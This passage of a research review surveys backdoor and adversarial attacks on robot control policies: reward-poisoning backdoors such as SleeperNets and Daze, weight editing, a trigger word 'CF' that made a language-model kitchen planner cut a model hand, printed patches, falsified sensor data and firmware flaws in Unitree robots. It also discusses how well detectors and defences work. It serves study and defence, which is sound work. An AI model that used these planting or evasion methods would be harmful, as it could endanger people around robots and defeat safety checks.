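Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning policies, using six Atari games. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of the image. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch and changed the reward to +1 if the policy took the attacker's chosen action and −1 otherwise. The policy therefore learned to take that action whenever the patch appeared. The rewards in all other steps were genuine, so it also learned to play the game.

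Altering 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%, was enough to make the policies take the attacker's chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. When it was absent, they played about as well as normal policies. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, a tampered policy lost a life after about 24 steps with the patch in view. An ordinary policy shown the same patch lasted 723 steps, so the patch did no harm by itself.

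These fixed rewards can fail when the attacker's action has serious consequences. Suppose the action sends the example car off the road two seconds later, a penalty that counts for 82 points in the current decision. The attacker's reward for obeying the trigger is only 2 points higher than for ignoring it, so the policy learns to ignore it. A much larger reward can instead lead the policy to take a slower route to collect more of the attacker's bonuses.

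Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved with two small examples that no fixed reward works for every task. Their own attack waits until a practice run is over, when the attacker can see what followed each action, and then edits the record. If a⁺ is the attacker's action, the reward for a step t with the trigger becomes

r′ₜ = [aₜ = a⁺] − γ V(sₜ₊₁),

where the square bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. When training adds up the return from this step, the later rewards contribute γ V(sₜ₊₁) on average, which cancels the last term. The policy therefore gets 1 for obeying and 0 for anything else, even if obeying causes a crash. In the car example, the attacker adds 82 points to hide the future penalty. A further correction, to the reward just before the trigger, stops the attack from making earlier actions look better or worse than they are.

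This guarantees that any policy that is optimal in the altered training problem always obeys the trigger and is also optimal in the original task when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows V exactly. In practice, the attacker estimates V from the recorded run, and training finds a good policy rather than an optimal one.

SleeperNets achieved 100% trigger success in all six simulated tasks, which included merging onto a motorway, driving a small robot car and trading bitcoin. Rathbun and colleagues measured success by adding the trigger to every observation of a normal run and checking which action the policy preferred. A score of 100% means that the policy always preferred the attacker's chosen action, not that every run ended in a crash. The tampered policies kept at least 96.5% of the normal return. With the trigger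 in 0.5% of the training steps, a version of TrojDRL that could not override the agent's actions scored 57% on the motorway task. In Breakout, SleeperNets needed to alter just 0.001% of steps, because it stopped adding triggers whenever the policy already responded to them as intended.

### Triggers made of movement

An attacker who can influence a machine only by moving near it has little use for a patch in the corner of a screen. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger in simulated contests between two robots. They trained one policy to win, and another to lose as quickly as possible by reversing the reward and adding a penalty for every step. They then wrote a program that switched from the winning policy to the losing one when the opponent stood still for a moment, and trained a single network with memory to imitate recordings of its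 play, so the finished network contains no visible switch.

| Contest | Wins by a normal policy | Tampered policy, no trigger | Tampered policy, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Race between humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo between humanoids | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

An opponent that wastes time standing still should lose more often, so the backdoor probably caused the drop in the victim's wins. However, most of the humanoid races with the trigger ended in a tie, and the victim lost only 21% of them, compared with 52% without the trigger.

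BACKDOORL also needed far more tampering than TrojDRL. In the four-legged race, the victim still won 44% of triggered games at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 26% at a rate of 40%. The attacker in this study can tamper that much because they are the developer who supplies the finished policy and controls all of its training.

In *Stop-and-Go* (2020), Wang, Sarkar and colleagues put a movement trigger into a driving policy. The policy controlled one automated car among simulated human drivers on single-lane and two-lane circuits. It was meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which small differences in speed grow until everyone is repeatedly braking and accelerating. The trigger was a specific combination of the positions and speeds of nearby cars, which a malicious driver could help create without touching the automated car's sensors.

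In one version, the trigger makes the automated car brake or accelerate in a way that brings the waves back. The waves travel away from the attacker, so the cause is hard to trace. In the other version, meant for insurance fraud, the attacker drives in front and brakes unusually hard, and the automated car speeds up and hits the attacker's car. The shrinking gap between them keeps the trigger active until the crash.

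Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor by retraining a normal controller on a mixture of genuine examples and false ones that paired the trigger with the wrong acceleration. The controller lost at most 1% of its normal reward. The researchers chose trigger values that were physically possible and close to ordinary traffic, so that the false examples would not stand out. But this also means that a driver might set off the backdoor by accident and expose it.

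### A simulator that punishes disobedience

The maker of a simulator usually has no access to the rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues get round this by changing what happens after each action. Their attack, called Daze, has three parts:

1. In about 1% of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation.
2. If the policy responds with the attacker's action, the simulator does not carry it out. It shows the same scene again without the trigger, and training continues as if nothing had happened.
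3. If the policy responds with anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for several steps. The further the response was from the attacker's action, the longer this lasts.

Random commands nearly always earn less reward than sensible ones, so training with the customer's unaltered reward function teaches the policy to obey the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to the one for SleeperNets, assuming that acting at random is never the best strategy.

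On three simulated machines with continuous motor commands (a running robot, a hopping leg and a reaching arm), Daze's trigger succeeded between 92% and 99% of the time, with no clear loss of normal performance. The random commands affected at most another 2% of training steps. In the same tests, a version of SleeperNets adapted to continuous commands succeeded less than 8% of the time. An attack's perfect scores on tasks with a short list of possible actions are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on robots, which mostly use continuous commands.

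The length of the punishment affected the attack's success more than the number of triggers did. When the trigger appeared in 1% of the hopping leg's training steps, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with the shortest punishment tested and 96% of the time with the longest.

### Tampered code and edited weights

Vyas and colleagues describe two attacks that don't require the attacker to be present during training. The first, TrojanentRL, is hidden in the part of a software library that stores recent steps for the learning algorithm, and it alters rewards when a trigger appears. In six Atari games, the trigger's success rate ranged from 23% to 100%, and the policies kept 76% to 100% of their normal performance. Retraining the policy with the same library plants the backdoor again, so Vyas and colleagues call the attack robust against every defence based on retraining. However, a developer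 could defeat it by using a clean copy of the library.

The second attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a trained policy and uses no training data. The attacker picks a neuron in the first layer and disconnects it from every pixel outside a small patch. The attacker then sets the remaining weights so the neuron responds only to one pattern, and connects it through the later layers to the chosen action.

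Suppose the patch has four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and their weights are 10, −10, 10 and −10. The pattern white, black, white, black gives a sum of 20. If the attacker subtracts 19.5, the neuron's output is 0.5 for that pattern. If the four pixels differ from the pattern by a total of 0.05 or more, the output is zero and the policy behaves normally.

InfrectroRL achieved at least 99% trigger success in the same six games, and the policies kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance. The editing takes minutes on a graphics processor. However, a street camera doesn't reproduce a pattern exactly as an Atari game does, so with the weights in the example, a slight change in the light would switch the backdoor off. An attacker could make the neuron more tolerant, but it would then be more likely to respond to ordinary scenes.

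Reported success rates can also vary widely depending on who runs the test. When Vyas and colleagues tested TrojDRL, it succeeded only 27% of the time in Breakout and 33% in the game Q\*bert. *SleeperNets* and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* report success rates for TrojDRL of 98% or more in Breakout and 88% to 98% in Q\*bert.

### Backdoors on real robots

Two groups reported backdoors on real robots in early 2026. Rathbun and colleagues trained policies in a simulator containing Daze and copied them to robots with depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view. The trigger was a foam plus sign hung from the ceiling.

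In one task, a small wheeled robot had to let another robot pass before crossing an intersection. When the foam sign was in view, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. In the other task, a larger robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. When the sign was in view, it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

In simulation, trigger success was 92% at the intersection and 93% in the ball task, and the backdoored policies' normal return was 5% and 11% lower than that of untampered policies. The evidence from the real robots is videos and speed recordings from a few runs, which show that the backdoors can work but not how often. The researchers also made the room and the simulator as similar as possible, with plain walls to hide the background.

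Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured the success of a backdoor attack on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3. The robot used a camera and a laser rangefinder to reach a goal in a room with fixed obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which could make the robot turn left or right, drive straight on or stop. The attack worked in 83.5% of trials. Without the patch, the backdoored policy reached the goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a normal policy.

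The attack altered the 5% of training steps that most influenced what the policy learned. An image generator produced many versions of the patch during training, and the program randomly changed their brightness, contrast and size. The attack's success rate fell to 43% with one fixed version of the patch, and was 52% when the attacker chose training steps at random.

Older attacks did much worse on the same robot, with TrojDRL reaching 34.5% and SleeperNets 21.3%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a fixed trigger is unreliable because the attacker can't control the laser readings, but this is a guess without a test on a robot that has only a camera. The comparison also favours the new attack because it adds training updates that push the policy directly towards the attacker's command whenever the patch appears, while TrojDRL and SleeperNets have to influence the policy through rewards. Someone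 who can add training updates effectively controls the training, but the paper describes an attacker who only inserts patches into the data.

A different kind of experiment made the news in October 2026. Researchers at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in a large language model that turned spoken requests into plans for a kitchen robot. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a normal plan of six steps, from finding an apple to cutting it. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) reports that when the letters "CF" followed the request, the robot made its cutting motion on a model human hand instead of the plastic apple.

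The attack targeted the language-model planner, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence that a word could trigger a walking or steering policy. It does illustrate the same supply-chain problem, since many robotics companies get their language models from others. The Binghamton team also built a defence, PROTEA, in which another language model checks each planned action against the earlier ones. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. The university's announcement did not include a detection rate.

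### How realistic is the access?

SleeperNets assumes that the attacker has broken into the computer where training takes place. Such an intruder could do plenty of other damage, but a backdoor remains after the intruder loses access and is copied to every machine that receives the policy. A company that trains policies for others could plant a backdoor without breaking in.

The makers of simulators and libraries have less access to any one customer but can reach many. Open code makes tampering easier to find, and Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the customer can inspect. Open code is not a complete solution, however, since in 2024 a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, turned out to have hidden a backdoor in it.

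Another practical difficulty with Daze is that the attacker has to choose a harmful action in advance, without knowing the customer's task. In the experiments, the researchers knew the machines and picked commands that would make them fail, but the same commands might make an unfamiliar robot stand still.

### Would anyone notice?

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a good backdoor, because the attacker aims to leave normal performance unchanged. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A patch of nine pixels with 256 brightness levels each has about 5 × 10²¹ possible patterns, which would take about 150 million years to test at a million per second. Physical triggers should be easier to set off by accident, since they have to work from different distances and angles.

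Some detectors look for traces of tampering in the training data. *Activation clustering* groups examples by the activity they cause inside the network, in the hope that those with a trigger will form a separate group. Kiourti and colleagues found that it failed against TrojDRL, where only one step in 4,000 had the trigger. Even when they raised the share to 10%, the triggered images were still grouped with normal ones, because several different ordinary situations also led the policy to choose the same action.

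Another detector, *Neural Cleanse*, needs only the finished network. For each possible action, it computes a small patch that makes the network choose that action on almost any image. It found a patch close to the real trigger when TrojDRL's trigger always caused the same action, but not when it caused random actions. It also needs a short list of possible actions, which a steering policy with continuous commands doesn't have.

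Later defences designed for reinforcement learning have had mixed results. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) targets BACKDOORL and its close variants. BIRD and SHINE look for triggers in the observations and retrain the policy to ignore them. In tests by Vyas and colleagues, both defences repaired policies with TrojDRL backdoors but failed against InfrectroRL. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the repaired TrojDRL policies scored about 20 with the trigger present, while the InfrectroRL policies scored about −20.

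Retraining on normal data without looking for the trigger is simpler but unreliable. Wang and colleagues retrained their BACKDOORL victim agents on 1,000 normal games. The agents' win rate in triggered games then rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three contests and fell by 5 in the fourth. Further retraining made almost no difference. Normal games rarely contain the trigger, so retraining on them does little to change the network's response to it.

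Checks on the training process are more promising against some attacks. A developer can keep a separate record of the states, recalculate the rewards from this record and compare them with the ones the learning algorithm used. This should expose TrojDRL and SleeperNets if the attacker can't also alter the record. It won't expose Daze, whose rewards are genuine, or InfrectroRL, which changes the weights after training. Digital signatures can reveal changes made to a policy's file after its developer signed it, but not a backdoor that was already there.

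A developer who suspects a simulator has been tampered with could replay the same states and commands in a second, independent simulator to look for differences. Ordinary domain randomisation also causes differences, but it should not scramble a robot's commands just after the robot ignores a particular sign. Rathbun and colleagues say that detectors will need to find this kind of link between the trigger, the policy's response and the random commands, and that it will be difficult to do so without many false alarms.

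## Laboratory attacks on real robots and vehicles

A robot trained well and without interference is harder to attack successfully than the wheeled robots, which had backdoors planted during training. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt on hardware, an attack on a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. The winning team had used this policy in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The policy was trained in simulation with domain randomisation and rarely failed in the field.

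### Toppling ANYmal

Shi and colleagues trained a learned adversary against the frozen policy in a simulator. Every 20 milliseconds, the adversary received the same readings as the policy and falsified two of them:

- the operator's command, which it could set to any speed up to 0.5 metres a second along each axis, with a turning rate of up to 29 degrees a second;
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, which it could shift by up to 3 degrees about each axis.

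Neither could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per step, so a tilt error took at least a fifth of a second to grow from zero to 3 degrees.

Errors of that size also occur without an attacker, and the attack differs from them mainly in its timing. When the researchers compared ANYmal's estimate with a motion-capture system on a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3 degrees, and it tends to grow on rough or slippery ground.

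The obvious reward for the adversary is the negative of the robot's own reward, but an adversary trained that way never toppled the robot. A fall earned it nothing, whereas a robot that kept walking badly went on earning it points. Shi and colleagues instead took a point from the adversary for every step the robot stayed up, and added

c₁ g + c₂ (ωₓ² + ωᵧ²) + c₃ Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ| / τⱼ,ₘₐₓ − 1).

Here g runs from −1 for a level robot to 1 for one on its back, ωₓ and ωᵧ are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches, and τⱼ is the torque in joint j. These terms reward tilting, shaking and overloaded joints, so the adversary is rewarded for progress before it causes its first fall. A further penalty on large weights in the adversary's network kept its output smooth. Without it, the output flipped between the extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

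The robot lost its balance with tilt errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees, both in simulation and in the laboratory. The researchers ran the hardware tests on flat ground and stopped them before the robot hit the floor. They did not state how many tests they ran.

In these tests the researchers added a third kind of disturbance, forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet, which they could apply only in simulation. None of the three kinds toppled the robot alone, but any two of false commands, tilt errors and foot forces together did. Testing each kind separately, within the same limits, would therefore have missed the weakness.

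### What ordinary tests missed

To compare the learned adversary with standard safety tests, Shi and colleagues used a simpler walking policy in simulation. The robot walked forwards at 0.4 metres a second while a program pushed its body with up to 100 newtons (roughly the weight of a ten-kilogram load) along each axis. The four standard tests were a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions every two seconds, and a single blow lasting a fifth of a second. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary, with the same limit on force, made the robot fall every time.

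If a robot doesn't fall in a thousand trials with random pushes, we can be 95% confident that its chance of falling is below about 0.3% per trial. But those trials provide almost no evidence about pushes that someone has timed to the robot's stride.

People also found the weakness hard to exploit. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot, using a joystick to push it and override its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and the quickest of them needed four seconds on average. For this comparison, the researchers withheld the joint readings from the adversary and limited it to five actions a second, but it still toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds. The adversary had an advantage, though, because it had a whole training run to practise.

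A policy trained with domain randomisation, in this case random pushes of up to 100 newtons, withstood larger attacks than one trained without it, but a new adversary with the same limit also toppled the randomised policy.

Retraining on the attacks worked better. Shi and colleagues kept training the competition policy, replacing the random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. A much larger share can make a robot overcautious. New adversaries trained against the improved policy failed using tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the robot, even when the operator also shoved it. The retrained robot also coped better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy quickly lost its balance. It followed commands about as accurately as before.

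The failure of a new attack does not prove that no attack would work. In another simulated example, the researchers deliberately trained a policy with pushes only from the front and back. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining fixed that weakness, a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. The attacks on the competition policy also did not alter the 208 height measurements of the ground around the robot, which Shi and colleagues expect to be vulnerable too.

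To carry out this attack, an attacker needs a copy of the policy to practise on and must be able to read the robot's sensor data and rewrite both the commands and the tilt estimate fifty times a second. As with the delivery robot, an intruder with that much control could probably cause a crash more simply.

The experiment is more useful as a safety test, since tilt errors and awkward commands also occur by accident. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such a failure in normal operation "non-negligible", but it may still be small, because random disturbances in their push tests never exposed the weakness in the simpler policy.

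### Printed patterns

Placing a pattern in front of a robot requires far less access. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tried this on an Anki Vector, a toy robot with a camera, in what they describe as the first attack of its kind on a physical robot. The Vector had learned to drive around a walled playground through deep Q-learning, the method used in the Atari programs. It could go forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 3 points for each move forward and lost 10 for each collision.

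The attackers wanted a pattern that would make the robot choose the worst of its three actions. With the policy's weights, they could calculate how each pixel affected the choice. Without them, they had to find out by asking. They made one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compared the policy's answers:

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ [L(s + h eᵢ) − L(s − h eᵢ)] / 2h.

L measures how far the policy is from choosing the bad action, h is the small change in brightness, and eᵢ picks out pixel i. A picture of 84 by 84 pixels needs 14,112 such queries. Pan and colleagues reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,000 by testing random pixels first and then searching only around those that mattered. They also randomly varied the pattern's brightness, contrast, rotation and visible area while computing it, to prepare it for a real room.

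The researchers tested the printed patch in five positions, with the robot at fifty viewing angles. Directly in front of the robot, the patch succeeded 55% of the time when the attackers knew the weights and 50% when they did not. In the other four positions, it succeeded 33% to 48% of the time with the weights and 29% to 38% without them. Knowing the weights added only 4 to 10 percentage points. Placement mattered more, which is a problem for an attacker who cannot control the direction a robot comes from.

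The results compare the two attacks only with each other, not with an ordinary picture in the same place. With only three actions to choose from, a robot that meets any unfamiliar object will sometimes choose the bad one, so the computed pattern may not account for all of the attacks' success.

Patches work better when the attacker has also tampered with the policy's training, because the policy has then learned to respond to them. Huang and colleagues' floor patch controlled a TurtleBot3 in 83.5% of trials. When they repeated the test on a policy trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, the patch succeeded in 76.3% of trials.

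The strongest results for printed patches come from robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports tests on an industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA, a model that learned from recorded demonstrations. The attackers placed an 18-centimetre printed square in the workspace, roughly facing the overhead camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition, and drops that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the comparison was again with no patch, and a stiff square facing the camera would look out of place to anyone working nearby.

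*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes a better control, though in simulation. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch in view and 39.5% with an ordinary patch, so even a harmless patch can raise the failure rate by 16 percentage points. When the attackers knew the model's weights, their adversarial patch made it fail every time.

The same study put a printed patch in front of a real Franka arm that was moving a slice of bread to a basket. The arm went to the position the attackers had chosen and stayed there. It resumed work when they removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. Even from a single sequence, this is good evidence that the patch caused the stop, because a random fault would be unlikely to appear and disappear with the patch.

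*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a patch attack carried out without access to the victim model. It reports that the robot failed in every real-world test, including three with the patch in different places, but the evidence is mostly video. According to the paper, such attacks are harder on hardware because the robot smooths its planned path and spare freedom of movement in its joints can partly make up for a bad decision.

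Vision-language-action models usually learn from demonstrations, so these results are better evidence about neural networks that control robots from camera images than about reinforcement learning.

### A hostile robot in a team

Cooperating robots must react to one another, so an attacker who controls one can influence the rest. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, using ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines used in teaching and research. The robots had learned in simulation to gather in one place. The researchers then took over one of them and tried to keep the group apart.

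The hostile robot also learned in simulation, without access to the others' weights. It trained in three steps:

1. A network learned to predict each victim's next action from the state of the group and everyone's current actions.
2. A second learned agent chose, for each victim, the action that would do the group most harm in the long run.
3. The hostile robot earned a bonus when its own movement made a victim more likely to take that action.

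During training, the attackers could see the positions of all the robots. In the real arena, the hostile robot had only its own observations.

Li and colleagues ran each attack ten times on the real robots. Under four older attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new attack, it lured one of the nine other robots to its side, while the remaining eight still gathered. The new attack also scored significantly higher than the older ones, but the score measures the distance between all the robots, including the hostile one, so the hostile robot can raise it just by driving away. The lured robot is therefore a more convincing result than the higher score.

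### Drones and stand-ins for cars

There is little evidence from real hardware on attacks against drones with learned controllers. In the bachelor's thesis *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors against Cyber-Attacks* (University of Manchester), Belkadi (2024) trained one network to fly a drone and another to falsify the control signals on their way to the motors. In simulation, the attack began two seconds into each flight and always caused a crash. The attacking network had mostly learned to cut the power to the motors or turn all four up to the maximum, simple attacks that an intruder with the same access would hardly need reinforcement learning to devise.

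Belkadi ran the attack on real drones only with a countermeasure switched on. One of the two drones, the Agilicious, can reach 131 kilometres an hour, so for safety the learned networks only planned its path and a conventional controller flew it. The drone left its course after the attack began and then recovered. These flights show the countermeasure working, but not how much damage the attack would have done without it.

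Rathbun and colleagues used a backdoor to make two wheeled robots collide at an intersection, in a test meant to represent self-driving cars. The policy had been trained on simulated depth images and still worked on the real robots, whose sensors produced noisier images. But the robots were Turtlebot2s, which set the speeds of their left and right wheels separately and, unlike a car, can turn on the spot. We can therefore learn little from the test about whether a car's steering, weight and speed would give it more or less chance to recover.

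The hardware tests differ greatly in what the attacker could do and in how many trials they involved:

| Machine and study | How the victim learned | Attacker's access | Attacker's knowledge | Hardware trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal; Shi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in simulation | Commands and tilt estimate | Can run the policy; needs no weights | Number not stated | Lost balance at 3 degrees, not at 2; withstood 5 after retraining |
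| Anki Vector; Pan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Printed patch | Weights, or queries only | 50 viewing angles in each of 5 positions | 33–55% success with weights, 29–50% without |
| Turtlebot2 and Fetch; Rathbun and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in a tampered simulator | Simulator, then a foam sign | Rewards and policy hidden | Videos, and speed recordings from two runs per task | Collision; dropped ball |
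| TurtleBot3; Huang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with tampered data | Training, then a floor patch | Details of the training | Number unclear | 76% or 84% success, depending on the algorithm |
| Ten e-puck2 robots; Li and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in simulation | One robot in the team | No weights; all positions during training | 10 per method | One of nine victims lured away |
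| Crazyflie and Agilicious drones; Belkadi | Reinforcement learning in simulation | Control signals | Can run the policy | 20 per condition on the Agilicious | Agilicious recovered with a countermeasure on |
| ROKAE arm; *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | Demonstrations | Printed patch | Unclear | 50 per condition on each of 2 tasks | Task success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
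| Franka arm; *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Probably demonstrations | Printed patch | Unclear | One sequence pictured | Arm froze while the patch was in view |
| Robot under a vision-language-action model; *When Robots Obey the Patch* | Probably demonstrations | Printed patch | No access to the victim model | Number unclear; 3 for patch position | All failed |

### Is learning the cause?

Sensor attacks crashed drones long before drones had learned controllers. A conventional autopilot such as ArduCopter estimates the drone's position and tilt with a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the next state from the motion sensor and then corrects the prediction with other readings, such as GPS. Control algorithms written by engineers turn the estimate into motor commands. Researchers have disturbed gyroscopes with sound, taken over drones with false GPS signals, and used electromagnetic interference to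 corrupt data on its way from the sensor to the computer.

Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2024), in *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation*, found that one false message can put a drone's motion sensor into power-saving mode, because the drone's internal links do not check who sent the command. Depending on the sensor model, the suspended sensor then delivers old values, default values or nothing. In the experiments, this could halt the Kalman filter and with it the autopilot's calculations, after which the drone crashed or strayed more than 30 metres from its route. The detectors tested in the study missed the attack. An attacker can send the message through a tampered component or by electromagnetic interference, and the effect continues after the attacker has gone.

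Erba and colleagues tested the stages of the attack in different environments, so the 30 metres is not a measurement from an attack on a drone in service. They also used reinforcement learning to choose when to suspend the sensor. Only the attacker learned in their study, although in this field one might expect the victim to be the learning system.

False sensor data can therefore bring down a machine that has no neural network. Shi and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison of learned and conventional controllers when they attacked a *model predictive controller*, which uses equations of motion to plan the next few moments and updates the plan at every step. Their method toppled a simulated Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, with the same limits on false commands and tilt errors as in the attack on ANYmal. A conventional controller can thus have the same kind of weakness as a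 learned one, but the results don't establish which is more fragile, because the robots differed and the researchers did not look for the smallest error that would topple the A1.

The luring of the e-puck2 is also weaker evidence against learned controllers than it looks. If an engineer had instead programmed each robot to head for the average position of its neighbours, a hostile robot that drove slowly away would shift that average, and the others would follow to some extent.

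The printed patches, by contrast, can affect a machine when a neural network interprets its camera images. A walking controller that receives only joint angles and tilt cannot react to a poster. But many robots with conventional controllers also use such a network to find objects, and the robot arms failed after learning from demonstrations. The common factor therefore seems to be neural vision, whether or not the network learned by reward.

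Learning from rewards matters most for backdoors such as Rathbun and colleagues' Daze, which depends on it. An attacker can also hide malicious instructions in ordinary control software, but a reviewer can read that software line by line, which nobody can yet do with a neural network's few million weights.

A fair test would put a learned and a conventional controller on the same robot, give the attacker equal access to both, and measure the smallest disturbance that makes each one fail. None of these groups did this on hardware. The learned controller could prove more robust, since ANYmal's policy coped with caves and mountain paths, and retraining removed the weakness the researchers found.

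### What a few staged trials can show

A single success proves that an attack can work outside a simulator, but gives little evidence of how often it will. If an attack succeeds in three trials out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level, and if it fails in all three, the rate could be as high as 63%. ANYmal's fall at 3 degrees is therefore a firmer finding than its survival at 2 degrees, unless the researchers ran many more tests than they showed. The ROKAE arm had 50 trials per condition, which gives a much narrower range. Its measured success rate of 12% under attack means a true rate of roughly 6% to 24%.

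Even those ranges apply only to one policy in one room. More trials with the same weights and the same print do not show how another policy would react, and policies can differ widely. When Rathbun and colleagues tested their adapted version of SleeperNets in the simulated ball-carrying task, its average success was 75%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. This spread suggests that the attack worked almost perfectly on some trained policies and hardly at all on others, so a hardware test of a single policy could have made it look either highly effective or ineffective.

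The test setup can make an attack look stronger or weaker. The plain walls around Rathbun and colleagues' robots helped the policies, including their backdoors, carry over from simulation to the real robots. The level floor probably helped ANYmal withstand the attack. In simulation, an adversary that could also sense the terrain turned the robot towards a flight of stairs before toppling it, which would be too risky to try with an expensive robot in a laboratory. Stopping the robot early also meant that the test could not measure the damage from a fall.

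Showing that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials with no successes, and any of those trials might break the robot. Few laboratories can run that many, so a handful of hardware trials may be most useful for checking a simulator. ANYmal lost its balance at 3 degrees and stayed up at 2, both in simulation and on hardware, which is a good reason to take its simulated results on flat ground seriously. The hardware trials don't check the simulated results for stairs or for the foot forces, which the researchers applied only in simulation.

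## Weaknesses found in robots and vehicles on the market

Shi and colleagues could falsify ANYmal's commands and tilt readings because they had full access to the robot. An outsider would have to break in first, and researchers who examine commercial robots have repeatedly found ways to do so. Most of the flaws they find are ordinary mistakes in wireless and network software, unrelated to neural networks.

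### Unitree's G1

The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, costs about $20,000 and weighs roughly 40 kilograms. On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain *root access* (full administrative control) on the computer that controls its movement. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), both work on the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the basic G1. One attack requires a connection to the robot's network, while the other can be started from within Bluetooth range without pairing.

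The Bluetooth attack relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service. A secret key protects each robot's wireless settings, but the service gave that key to anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. Errors in the robot's Wi-Fi set-up software then let the attacker take over the robot. One of these errors was of a type that existed decades before humanoid robots (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

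A compromised G1 could also attack another G1 nearby, so an intrusion might spread without further action by the attacker. Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room, and nobody knows how far an intrusion would spread through a warehouse.

Unitree fixed at least part of the problem in July 2026, when it made the cloud service check who owns a robot before releasing the key. After that, the published attack worked only for someone whose account was linked to the target or who already had its key. The faulty software on the robot needed a separate fix. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected and rates the severity of the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 out of 10. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not identify a version that fixed it. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026),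 Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 four days later, and it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this.

This was the third such disclosure about Unitree robots in a year. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre revealed a flaw that gave attackers root access to two of the company's four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. An exploit could also spread from robot to robot, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The same flaw affected all four models because they share firmware, according to the US government's vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). Like the 2026 Bluetooth attack, the exploit used the feature that sets up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth.

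In between, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two more flaws in the Go2. Laflamme and another researcher had pooled their money to buy the robot and spent seven days working on it. Unitree's robots are cheap enough for independent researchers to buy and take apart, so the number of flaws found in them is not evidence that more expensive robots are safer.

### Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

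The Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has published two sets of flaws in it. The first, in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), included a critical flaw that let an attacker pose as the operator's tablet and take full control. The robot can receive commands over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, and it neither encrypted its link with the tablet nor checked who was sending the commands.

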